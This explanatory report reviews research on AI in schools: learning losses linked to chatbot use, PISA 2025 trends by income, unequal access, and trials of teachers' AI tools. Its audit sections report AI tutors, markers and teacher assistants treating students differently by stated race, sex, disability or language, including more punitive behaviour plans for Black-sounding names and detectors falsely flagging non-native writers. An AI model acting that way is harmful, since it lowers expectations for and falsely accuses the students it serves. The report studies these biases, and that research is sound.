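Some groups seem to lose more because they use AI more. Boys in the Chinese county lost 21.6% in the monthly exams and girls 18.4%. Similar shares had taken up AI (82% of boys and 80% of girls), but boys reported using it for more hours a week. Strömberg and colleagues calculated that if losses depended only on those hours, boys would have lost 21.3% and girls 18.6%, which would account for most of the actual difference. Girls were already ahead in exams, so the gap between the sexes grew.

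Boys aren't necessarily at greater risk everywhere. Among American teenagers, boys and girls use chatbots at similar rates and mostly for the same tasks, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*.

Losses also varied by age. Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 9 lost 24%, compared with 17% in grades 10 to 12. Teachers said older pupils had more supervised work and used AI less freely. On the American platform ALEKS, by contrast, time on word problems fell much more among older students than among middle schoolers. Younger pupils may be more vulnerable for other reasons, such as having more basic skills still to learn, but these studies don't separate such reasons from how easily pupils of each age can use a chatbot.

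In a survey of North American students by Choudhuri and colleagues, those who enjoyed technology more, were more willing to take risks with it, or were more confident in using computers reported reflecting less, feeling less need to understand why things work, and thinking less critically. The researchers had expected that being good with technology might protect students. Being further along in a degree or having more experience with AI made no clear difference.

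The differences are small. A student whose confidence with computers is one standard deviation above average would be at about the 44th percentile for critical thinking, instead of the 50th. Heavier use of AI accounted for more than 80% of this link. Enthusiasts used AI more, and people who used it more reported thinking less critically, but the survey doesn't show that the same amount of AI use harms enthusiasts more than other students. As with the survey's other results, students who already think less critically may also turn to AI more.

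Confidence with computers is also different from skill, since a confident student may never check an answer. Walker and colleagues report that in the American machine-learning trial, students learned more from ChatGPT if they were better at writing requests and at filtering and checking its answers. The trial only measured the skills students already had, so it doesn't show whether teaching these skills would help students who lack them.

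### Did AI hurt richer pupils' reading?

Between 2022 and 2025, PISA scores fell more among socio-economically advantaged pupils than among disadvantaged ones, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. In reading, advantaged pupils lost 20 points and disadvantaged pupils lost 4. In maths, advantaged pupils lost 14 points, while the change among disadvantaged pupils was too small to distinguish from zero. In science, advantaged pupils lost 8 points and disadvantaged pupils' scores were stable.

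This difference is probably too large for AI to be the main cause. AI could have contributed, because pupils from better-off families use chatbots more often, and pupils who copied their way through essays and summaries for two years might well read less carefully. But suppose daily use lowered a pupil's score by 28 points, the whole gap in science between pupils who drafted their writing with AI daily and those who never did. The share of daily users would still have to be 57 percentage points higher among rich pupils than among poor ones to produce a 16-point difference. Only about one pupil in five uses AI almost every day, so the real gap in use can't be anywhere near that large.

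PISA also tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time, and their scores reflect everything they have learned since early childhood, so OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* warns against attributing results to a single moment or policy. Average reading scores have been falling since about 2012. The causes Schleicher suggests in his OECD foreword, such as less reading for pleasure, don't explain why rich pupils would have been affected more.

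Meanwhile, the gap between high and low achievers has widened. OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that in every subject it is now the widest PISA has recorded. In science it grew by more than 15 points between 2018 and 2025. This gap can grow even as rich and poor pupils move closer together, because family background accounts for only 12% of the differences in science scores within countries. Most of the spread is between pupils from similar families.

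In PISA science tests, high achievers' scores have been largely stable, while low achievers are often doing worse than 20 years ago. If chatbots were affecting whole countries as they seem to have affected the Chinese county, high achievers' scores should have fallen towards everyone else's. Something else may be holding those scores up, but the PISA results don't support the idea that AI is mainly a problem for the best pupils.

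The gap between rich and poor pupils has narrowed, but poorer pupils didn't improve. Advantaged pupils still score 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged pupils, which is about four years of schooling by the OECD's rule of thumb. In science, 37% of disadvantaged pupils are low performers, compared with 12% of advantaged pupils.

### Rich and poor users

The obvious worry a few years ago, that poorer students wouldn't have AI at all, is still partly justified. In PISA, pupils who never use chatbots for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families, and the OECD suggests they may lack devices, reliable internet or paid AI tools. In the Chinese county, pupils from families earning 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month were 11 percentage points more likely to have taken up AI than the very poorest, but the richest pupils, with family incomes above 30,000 yuan, were only 7 points more likely. Having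 parents in knowledge-intensive jobs added 4 points.

In the United States, poorer teenagers rely on AI for schoolwork more than richer ones do. Pew surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Among those in households earning under $30,000 a year, one in five did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The share was similar in households earning up to $75,000, but only 7% in those earning more. Black and Hispanic teenagers were also more likely than white ones to do most of their schoolwork this way, and to say chatbots had been very helpful with it.

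PISA and Pew don't necessarily contradict each other. PISA asked how often pupils use chatbots, whereas Pew asked how much of their schoolwork they do with one. A pupil who uses a chatbot to check one paragraph every evening would count as a frequent user in PISA but not as a heavy user in Pew. PISA also averages over many countries, and in some of them poor pupils have much less access to computers than poor Americans do.

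If heavy users mostly have chatbots do their work for them, the American figures suggest that poorer teenagers will lose more. But "with a chatbot's help" could equally mean asking for explanations that another teenager would get from a parent or a private tutor. PISA offers some support for this second reading, since pupils in almost every country reported less family support than in 2022, and the decline was particularly common among disadvantaged pupils and boys. Nobody has yet compared how well rich and poor pupils who use chatbots equally heavily perform without them.

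Richer countries do not always use AI more. Cooperativa's *Uno de cada dos estudiantes chilenos usa IA en sus tareas* (2026) reports that 6% of Chilean pupils never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, compared with an OECD average of 14%. Chile's science scores are well below average. Among the countries with the best scores, pupils in Japan and Estonia use AI less than those in Korea and Singapore. The OECD speculates that weaker school systems may have adopted AI faster to make up for other problems.

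### Paid models, guidance and language

Paying for AI usually buys a more capable model or more use of it. This could give richer students an advantage, though less clearly than a private tutor would. A better model gives better explanations, but it also writes better essays, which makes students more tempted to hand their work over to it, as Contractor and Reyes point out. A subscription might therefore help a student who asks questions, but do nothing for one who copies, or leave her worse off.

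There is hardly any evidence on how unequal access to better AI tools affects students. Judging by their summaries, none of the 52 studies in Walker and colleagues' review compares a paid chatbot with a free one. The review lists unequal access as a question for future research.

There is better evidence that guidance is unequal. About six in ten pupils in PISA had been asked in lessons to judge the quality of information produced by AI, and disadvantaged pupils were less likely to have been asked. Pupils who had such lessons and used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than those who used it less or not at all. But once the OECD allowed for the backgrounds of pupils and their schools, it no longer found an average link between judging AI output in class and science scores. This may be because better schools are more likely to offer such lessons.

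Head teachers of disadvantaged schools also more often report a lack of digital devices, and in most countries they feel less prepared to teach with them. Pupils in schools that lack digital resources score 13 points lower in science on average than pupils in better-equipped schools, but only 2 points lower than those from similar backgrounds, so buying more laptops alone is unlikely to close much of the gap. In disadvantaged schools, 31% of pupils say devices distract their classmates in most or all science lessons, compared with 26% in advantaged ones.

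Language could matter as much as money, because a tutor is little use to a pupil who can't understand it. Chatbots can at least answer school questions well in some languages other than English. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese models correctly answered about 90% of questions from Chinese homework and practice exams. In an earlier test on the much harder college entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 72% right and the Chinese model Ernie Bot got 57%. Pupils in mainland China could not legally use GPT-4, so they were limited to the weaker model at the time.

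Good results in Chinese are weak evidence of how well a model will handle a language with two million speakers and few textbooks, because Chinese has more than a billion speakers and an enormous amount of text for models to learn from. Answering an exam question is also easier than working out from a pupil's muddled sentence what she has misunderstood. The summaries in the Stanford review include no study of the same tutor in two languages, so it is unknown how much pupils lose when they have to learn in a language the model handles less well.

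Chatbots could also reduce the disadvantage of being taught in a second language, which schools find hard to deal with. Across OECD countries, 71% of 15-year-olds born abroad to foreign parents mainly speak a language at home other than the one PISA tested them in. Few schools can give these students a physics teacher who speaks their language. A chatbot can explain a lesson in Arabic and then go through the same terms in German, although students may also be tempted to have it translate everything and learn less German.

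### Where teachers are scarce

The strongest argument that AI will narrow gaps is that it can help most where there are too few teachers. A pupil who would otherwise get no help gains more from an afternoon with a tutor than a pupil who has a good teacher and educated parents. The gains in Nigeria and Sierra Leone fit this argument, since they were larger than those from adding AI to existing software in Tennessee.

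Evidence from before ChatGPT also supports this. Strömberg and colleagues cite trials in India by Muralidharan and others, in which software that adjusted to each pupil's level greatly improved middle-school pupils' maths and Hindi, with lasting benefits. In Brazil, Ferman and colleagues (2021) tested automated feedback on essays for a school year with about 19,000 pupils in 178 public schools. Walker and colleagues report that the feedback raised pupils' essay scores, and that adding human graders didn't raise them further, even though pupils thought the feedback was better when people were involved. For this task, a school short of teachers lost little by using software.

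However, most of the successful programmes relied on people. Teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone and guided the after-school sessions in Nigeria. In a series of trials in rural China between 2010 and 2014, learning software had strong effects only when staff followed the instructions and closely watched how pupils used it. The Indian researchers also stressed supervision. In the maths meta-analysis by Strohmaier and colleagues, almost all of the gain disappeared where AI replaced the teacher.

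Schools that are short of staff have the strongest reason to buy AI tutors but are the least able to supervise their use. About four in ten pupils in OECD countries attend schools where the head says a lack of teachers hinders teaching, and in most countries such shortages are more common in disadvantaged schools. A similar share attend schools that are short of assistants, who could make sure pupils use the software properly. Without supervision, pupils may barely use it, as happened in two American districts.

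Teachers' unions fear that governments will buy software for poor children and keep hiring teachers for rich ones. Education International, the global federation of these unions, has responded to the PISA figures on staff shortages by calling on governments to fund public education fully. It has an obvious interest in more teaching jobs, but the fear isn't unreasonable. An AI tutor that raises scores by 0.2 SD compared with no help is well worth buying for a school that can't find a maths teacher. But if a government stops looking for one because of that result, pupils could end up worse off than if the tutor didn't exist.

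Even where AI helps poorer countries catch up, it may widen the gaps inside their classrooms. This seems to have happened in Sierra Leone, where pupils worked in pairs and the stronger partner may have asked more of the questions. Teachers can help narrow these gaps if they know who is struggling. In an American trial by Holstein and colleagues (2018), eight teachers wore glasses that showed them how each pupil was doing with a computer tutor. The teachers spent more of their time with pupils who were stuck, and the gap between strong and weak pupils narrowed.

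## Do AI tools treat groups of students differently?

In tests, AI tools often treat groups of students differently. When researchers gave AI models identical essays and changed only the description of the writer's race, sex, disability or language background, the feedback changed too. Names alone usually had weaker effects, and several studies of essay marking found little or no difference between the sexes. None of these tests followed real pupils, so it is unclear how much the differences affect learning. AI-text detectors can do more immediate harm, because a mistake can lead to a false accusation of cheating.

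### How an audit works

A practice has a disparate impact if it has worse results for one group than another, whether or not anyone intended it. A school that accepts homework only online may mean no harm to poorer pupils, but those without internet at home will hand in less of it.

Researchers usually test AI tools for unequal treatment with an audit. They submit the same piece of work many times, changing only the student's name or stated background, and compare the responses. Suppose an essay averages 4 marks out of 6 when the prompt describes the writer as white and 3.5 when it describes her as Black. The essay is the same, so its quality can't explain the gap. One pair of results proves little, though, because a chatbot can give the same essay different marks on different days.

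Pupils from different groups also write differently, and an audit that uses identical essays can't detect how a tool responds to those differences. A tool that never receives a pupil's name may still mark down essays in a particular dialect. To find out, researchers have to compare the tool's marks for real essays from each group with the marks of human experts, who may be biased themselves.

### Feedback on identical essays

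In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o, to comment as an English teacher would on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They then repeated the request with one extra sentence about the student, saying, for example, that she was Hispanic or had a learning disability.

When the extra sentence described an English language learner, the comments focused less on evidence and argument and more on spelling, verb tenses and apostrophes. Pupils described as Black got more praise and more encouragement to draw on personal experience, while those described as white got more comments on their claims and evidence. One model told a pupil described as a girl, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" Pupils described as boys were more often asked for better reasoning.

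To measure these changes, the researchers listed the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label. They then calculated what share of all the feedback those words made up, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label | Share without the label | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
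| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose words that were more common when the label was present, so the differences between rows are more informative. Calling the writer female changed the wording much less than calling the writer an English learner. Calling the writer white also raised the share of words typical of feedback to Black pupils, from 1.0% to 1.4%, so part of the effect comes from mentioning any race.

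Teachers rarely tell a chatbot a pupil's race, but they may well paste in an essay with a name on it. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha and Juan, the changes were smaller and less consistent. The results for disability and English-learner status are closer to ordinary use, because a teacher who wants adapted feedback has a reason to mention a pupil's disability or that the pupil is learning English.

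Some newer models also give different feedback depending on a student's sex. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 student essays. When told whether the writer was male or female, only the GPT and Llama models changed their feedback detectably. When it differed, writers described as male tended to get comments that left decisions to them, while those described as female got more instructions.

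The researchers also swapped gendered words inside the essays, changing "he" to "she" and "mother" to "father". In all six models, changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than the reverse. This is weaker evidence of unfairness to girls, since a boy can write about his mother. The swaps in each direction also used different essays, which may have differed in other ways.

### Tutoring and explanations

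A tutor's replies depend on what the pupil says, so it is harder to vary the pupil's background while holding everything else constant. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play the pupil. Five AI tutors got the same maths, physics and chemistry questions and were told, for example, that the pupil was an immigrant or came from a low-income family. The simulated pupil's instructions stayed the same. Another AI model then judged whether each reply identified the pupil's mistake, gave away the answer or offered a clear next step, among other things.

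The largest gaps concerned first language and immigration, while gaps by sex and income were smaller. The first-language gap in physics was 0.28 for a DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini, on a scale where 0 means neither group got better tutoring and 1 means one group always did. A gap of 0.28 means that about 64% of the differences, weighted by size, favoured one group and 36% the other.

These figures are averages that ignore direction, so they don't show which group got the worse tutoring. Even a perfectly fair tutor would score above zero, because random differences add up instead of cancelling out. GPT-5 mini answered only 150 physics questions, and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.08. The researchers treat anything above 0.10 as meaningful, so many of the smaller gaps could be noise, though the two largest are less likely to be.

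Training a model specifically to tutor didn't remove the gaps. Zhao and colleagues compared one such tutor with the ordinary model it was built from. The tutor's tone when correcting mistakes varied less between groups, but its first-language gap was larger in all three subjects. In maths, the gap was 0.14 for the tutor and 0.07 for the ordinary model.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied explanations rather than conversations. They invented profiles of 100 American and 100 Indian students and had four models explain the same problems to each. For American students, GPT-4o mini wrote at a reading level of grade 11.2 when the profile listed a high income and 10.6 when it listed a low one, a difference of 0.30 SD. The difference by disability was 0.38 SD. Income affected the explanations from all four models. Race made no significant difference in most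 comparisons. One model wrote more complex explanations for disabled Indian students.

### Helpful adaptation or lower expectations?

A lower reading level isn't necessarily a disadvantage. The formulas that Gupta and colleagues used measure things like word and sentence length, and many students would learn more physics from shorter sentences. Good teachers also routinely adapt their explanations.

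Teachers normally adapt their feedback to something the pupil has done. If a girl writes a strong argument full of tense errors, her teacher might explain the past tense and still challenge her weakest claim. When Tan and colleagues labelled the writer an English learner, the models had a reason to phrase their comments simply, but the essay contained no more errors than before. Its argument needed just as much work, yet the pupil would have received less feedback on it.

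One pair of explanations in Gupta and colleagues' audit shows how simplification can leave out content. Both covered the same circuit problem under the same length limit. The version for a wealthy student at an elite college worked through to the answer, while the version for a disabled student from a poor rural family used up its space on basics such as what a lamp and a capacitor do. Neither profile included any information about the student's ability in physics.

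Indian students who went to school in Hindi or a regional language also got simpler explanations, even when their profile said they attended one of the IITs, the country's most selective engineering colleges. These students had passed the same entrance exam as their classmates, so there was no reason to give them easier physics, though plainer English might help some of them.

Adapting material for struggling students can also harm them if it goes on too long. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted in Prothero's *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (2025), warns about tools that give struggling readers easier texts by default. An easier text may get a pupil through one lesson, but a pupil who reads nothing else all year won't progress towards the texts her classmates are reading.

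### Plans for pupils who misbehave

Torney's organisation assessed four AI assistants for teachers in August 2025: Gemini in Google Classroom, MagicSchool, Curipod and Khanmigo's teacher version. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the researchers asked Gemini and MagicSchool for a plan to help a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They made the same request 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans.

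The plans for Black-sounding names were more punitive overall. For Annie, Gemini recommended calm, consistent responses that would not escalate the situation. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, and for Kareem it gave little specific guidance. Torney thought the plans for Black-sounding names looked good individually. He noticed the pattern only when he compared the two full sets, which a teacher requesting a plan for one pupil would not have.

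This finding is less certain than those from the audits of feedback. Chalkbeat gives examples but not the size of the difference, and both companies said they could not reproduce it. With 50 plans in each set, if a recommendation appears in about half of them, its frequency has to differ between the sets by roughly 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Google still switched off the shortcut that offered to write such plans while it did more tests. MagicSchool said it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names.

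Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for behaviour plans or for the individual plans that American schools write for disabled pupils. Its reason, which applies to every pupil, is that such plans should draw on months of information from several people, whereas the AI has only a short description.

AI advice about a pupil's future can also vary with the pupil's background, and the models' biases don't always match those of humans. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of described students with their ratings of "a student" with no stated background. When the models had little other information, low-income students got ratings up to 0.59 points lower in graduation planning, much as human teachers expect less of poorer pupils. But Black girls got ratings 0.37 points higher in college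 counselling, whereas research has found that human counsellors underestimate Black students. Developers may have overcorrected for a known bias, or the models may have learned from text that encourages Black students to apply.

### Do AI markers agree with people equally for every group?

Early tests that changed how the prompt described the student found differences in marks as well as in comments. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same writing lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low income or a failing school. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that a third-grader's essay lost marks when the researchers changed "White" to "Black" in the prompt, but this single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

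Most schools that use AI to mark essays wouldn't give it a pupil's race, so comparisons with human marks on real essays are more relevant. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had a version of Google's Gemma 3 mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Human examiners had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model chose the same band 78% of the time.

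The model's agreement with examiners depended heavily on the writer's first language. When examiners put an essay in the high band, the model agreed 86% of the time for German speakers but only 52% of the time for Japanese speakers. Within each band, the model gave speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points more, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

But the bands are wide, which could explain some of the gap. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5. German speakers did much better on the test overall, so more of their high-band essays may have deserved a 5, while more of the Japanese speakers' essays may have only just earned a 4. Even a fair marker would then give the German speakers higher scores. The public data don't include the examiners' exact scores, so Gayed could not check this.

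Other studies found smaller differences or none. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues had GPT-4o mark about 5,600 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. The gap between its marks and those of human markers was almost the same for boys and girls. They also cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues, in which GPT-4's marking bias did not differ significantly by sex or first language. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested AI marking of French exams and found no bias by language or sex. The AI also made fewer errors than human markers. The bias check used essays on which human markers strongly agreed, so the result may not hold for essays that are harder to mark.

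Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o made larger errors when marking essays by some non-native speakers. In a separate session, they had it guess each writer's language background from the essay. Among writers whose background it guessed correctly, its marks differed from human marks by about 0.2 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a six-point scale. Among the other writers, this gap was close to zero.

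GPT-4o guessed whether each writer was a native speaker in a different session from the marking, so the guess can't have changed the mark. More likely, the features that revealed a non-native writer also made GPT-4o and the human markers judge the essay differently. GPT-4o guessed correctly for about 82% of essays, but guessing "native" every time would have been right for around 90%.

### When the human marks are biased

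Human marks are a poor standard if the markers are biased. Suppose examiners give essays with features of African American English half a point less than equally well-argued essays in standard English. A model trained to predict those marks will learn to take off half a point for the same features, because that makes its predictions more accurate.

Removing names from the essays won't help, because the penalty depends on the wording. Testing won't reveal the problem either if the developer compares the model's scores with those of the same examiners, because the scores will match equally well for every group.

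A model can also favour one dialect over another before anyone trains it to mark. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which continuations six models preferred for text written in African American English. All six leaned towards standard American English. The test did not involve marking essays, but a marker with the same preference might treat a valid grammatical form as an error.

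Adding more essays from the affected group may not be enough. Chinese speakers wrote 83 of the 480 essays used to train Gayed's model, more than speakers of any other language, yet the model still gave them below-average scores within each band. A model trained on more essays still learns to reproduce the examiners' scores, including any unfairness in them.

### How detectors mistake people for machines

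Some AI-text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word of an essay is, because AI-generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI-generated text to tell the two apart. A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the passage a student copied, but a detector gives only a verdict or a probability, which makes it hard for an honest student to prove it wrong.

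People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-writing detectors on TOEFL essays by non-native speakers and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but almost none of the American ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes these results.

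The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of vocabulary by having ChatGPT rewrite the essays. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. A student who wrote her own essay could therefore have made it less likely to be flagged by having AI rewrite it.

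Detectors have changed since then, and their results now differ greatly. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. The researchers treat the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as human-written, and the table shows how many of these the detectors wrongly flagged.

| Detectors | Manuscripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
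| Binoculars, DetectLLM-LRR, DiVeye, BiScope | under 1% |
| MAGE, LastDE+, Fast-DetectGPT | 17–25% |
| RADAR, RoBERTa | 88–93% |
| Log-rank, Log-likelihood, Entropy, GLTR | almost 100% |

A low figure isn't enough to recommend a detector, because one that never flagged anything would score zero. The study also has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't show that the worst detectors treat non-native writers worse than others. Those detectors may flag nearly all academic writing. Park and colleagues did not test commercial products such as Turnitin. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

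The company's records included each manuscript before and after professional editing, so the two versions had the same author and content. Editing reduced MAGE's false alarm rate from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. A student who pays for a proofreader could therefore become more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector her university uses.

Evidence about other groups is more limited. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 posts from the discussion site Reddit. It labelled 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people as AI-generated, compared with 1.5% from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, and the researchers could only infer who was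 autistic from where people posted.

The RoBERTa detector in Park and colleagues' study comes from the same OpenAI release, and it flagged 93% of academic manuscripts. The kind of writing evidently affects its results far more than whether the writer is autistic. A company's claim that its detector is 99% accurate means little unless the company tested it on the kind of work students submit.

There is less evidence about the commercial detectors that schools buy. Chambers and Kelley report Turnitin's claim that its own tests found more false alarms for non-native speakers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey doesn't show whether software or teachers' own suspicions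 caused the difference.

### What a false alarm rate means for a student

Even a small error rate can produce many false accusations, because students write most essays themselves. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 180 (90%) of those. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 800, then 8 of the 188 flagged students are innocent, or about 4%. If it wrongly flags 10%, then 80 of the 260 flagged students are innocent, or about 31%.

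Now suppose the university has two groups of students who cheat equally often, but the detector makes more mistakes about one of them.

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-written essays caught | 180 | 180 |
| Honest essays wrongly flagged | 8 (1%) | 80 (10%) |
| All flagged essays | 188 | 260 |
| Share of flagged students who are innocent | 4% | 31% |

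An honest second-language writer is ten times as likely to be accused of cheating as other honest writers. The detector flagged 26% of second-language writers' essays and 19% of the others, so a dean who saw only these totals might also conclude that second-language writers cheat more.

When fewer students cheat, a larger share of those accused are innocent. If students had AI write only 50 of the 1,000 essays, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would catch 45 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so about 17% of the accused would be innocent. With a 10% false alarm rate, 68% of the accused would be innocent.

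False alarms are also likely to affect the same students repeatedly. If a detector flags a student's essay because of her vocabulary and sentence structure, it may well flag her next one too. A teacher could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first, even though her writing style caused both.

AI detectors are more useful for comparing groups than for judging individuals. Contractor and Reyes could use one at Middlebury because they had randomly assigned students to the two groups. False alarms should have been about equally common in both, so a difference in the detector's results was still evidence of a difference in AI use. A teacher who suspects a single essay has no comparison group to account for false alarms.

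### Are human teachers any fairer?

Teachers have many of the same biases. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white ones, gave minority pupils more praise and less criticism, sometimes because they feared appearing racist. They also cite studies in which teachers expected less of pupils with learning disabilities and of English learners. American schools suspend Black pupils more often than white ones. So a tool that treats groups unequally could still be better than the person it replaces.

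None of the audits that changed labels shows whether AI tools are more or less biased than teachers, because none gave the same essays to teachers. A fair comparison would give the tool and a large sample of teachers the same essays with the same name changes. If the teachers marked essays with Black-sounding names 0.3 points lower and the tool marked them 0.1 points lower, the tool would be less biased in that respect.

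Such an audit would also need to check accuracy, since a tool that gave every essay 3 out of 6 would treat all groups alike but be useless. It should include real essays in different dialects, marked by several experts whom the researchers had also tested for bias. It would need to follow pupils long enough to see whether a difference in wording changes what they learn.

How widely a bias spreads matters as well as its size. A pupil has dozens of teachers, and if one underestimates her, the next may not. If every school in a district uses the same marking tool, she will face the same bias in every class that uses it. However, researchers can run a tool on thousands of essays in an afternoon and repeat the test after the developer has tried to fix the bias, which they can't do with teachers.

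They would have to repeat it regularly. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which the size and even the direction of a model's bias differed between versions. Developers have replaced many of the models in these audits, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so a school can't assume the results apply to the tool it uses now.

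## What happens to students when teachers use AI?

Students can gain or lose when their teachers use AI. In a large Turkish trial, students whose teachers got an AI tool for preparing lessons found their courses less interesting, and students of weaker teachers also did worse in exams. In an American trial, online tutors who could ask an AI for advice during a session taught more successfully, and the weakest tutors improved most. Students seem to learn about as much from an AI's comments on their work as from a person's.

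### How a teacher's AI reaches the student

Teachers' use of AI most commonly reaches students through lesson materials. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a blog post by a former Spanish teacher, describes a survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, Australia, three-quarters of whom used AI to develop course materials. If a chatbot writes a worksheet on adding fractions that begins with 3/8 + 5/12, a class of thirty pupils will start with a hard problem. An experienced teacher would probably move that problem to the end, but a new teacher may not notice it.

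AI can also comment on students' essays, or advise a teacher on what to say to a pupil who is stuck. Some teachers use it in front of the class. *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (Bhardwaj and Bhutoria, 2026) describes a trial in Rajasthan, India, in which teachers use a chatbot on the classroom smartboard to revise maths and science. Students who know or suspect that AI wrote their materials or feedback may take them less seriously. The audits of AI feedback showed that a tool may also treat some groups of students differently.

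Saving teachers time could help students too. In a trial by Roy and colleagues (2024), which Walker and colleagues include in their review, 259 science teachers in England prepared lessons either with ChatGPT and a guide to using it or without AI. Those with ChatGPT saved 25 minutes a week, or 31% of their preparation time, and their lesson plans were just as good. But the researchers did not measure what pupils learned from the lessons.

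### A lesson-planning tool in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (2026), by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth of the University of Pennsylvania, measured what happened to students. The study followed 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12 at 14 schools in a private Turkish chain. For ten weeks in spring 2025, some teachers had a tool built on GPT-4o and others taught as usual. The researchers randomly assigned whole subject departments, 85 in all, because teachers in the same department often share materials. Some of the departments with the tool also got weekly emails encouraging teachers to use it.

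The tool drew on national curriculum materials and had ready-made options for planning lessons, writing exams, giving feedback and dealing with misconceptions. After an hour of training, teachers used it mostly to request materials such as lecture notes, homework and tests, which made up about 66% of their conversations, according to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*. Only 16% were about teaching itself, such as how to correct a misconception. The typical conversation contained two messages from the teacher.

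Students whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 SD lower, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 46th percentile. Their confidence also fell, though this result is less certain. On average, their exam marks did not detectably change.

Students of lower-performing teachers did worse, losing 0.13 standard deviations in exams and 0.18 in confidence, according to the educational psychologist Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*. The researchers found no reliable harm to students of stronger teachers, and possibly a small gain. An outside body ran the exams, so differences in how strictly teachers mark can't explain the result.

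However, the researchers classed teachers as lower-performing if their students had done worse before the trial than their colleagues' students in the same department. Some of these teachers may be good teachers with difficult classes, so the tool may have harmed struggling students, whoever taught them.

The exams also make it hard to compare the two groups. Many students scored close to full marks, so a ceiling effect could have hidden harm or benefit to students of stronger teachers.

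The evidence for the loss of motivation has a different weakness, because the researchers did not measure motivation before the trial. With only 85 departments, one group could easily have started out slightly more interested in its courses, despite the random assignment.

Kirschner worries that poorer students will be harmed most, since he says they are more likely to have weak teachers and have less help at home. The trial can't test this because it took place in private schools and the researchers did not record family income.

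### Why students might lose interest

In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, Sungu suggests that teachers who use AI-generated material lose their "personal voice". A teacher who explains percentages with last night's football score may hold a class's attention better than a correct but generic worksheet. Sungu also suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. The researchers did not watch any lessons or analyse the materials, so both explanations are guesses.

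Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, links the drop in motivation to students knowing that their teachers used AI. Walker and colleagues say that nobody told the students, so being told can't have caused the drop, but some students may have guessed.

There is only weak evidence that it matters whether students know their feedback comes from AI. In an experiment by Morris and Maes (2026), which Walker and colleagues also describe, 148 adults received AI-written feedback on their programming. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People who thought it came from a person engaged with it somewhat more, but the difference could be due to chance. Those who doubted that a person had written it tended to lose interest, which is a reason for teachers not to present AI feedback as their own.

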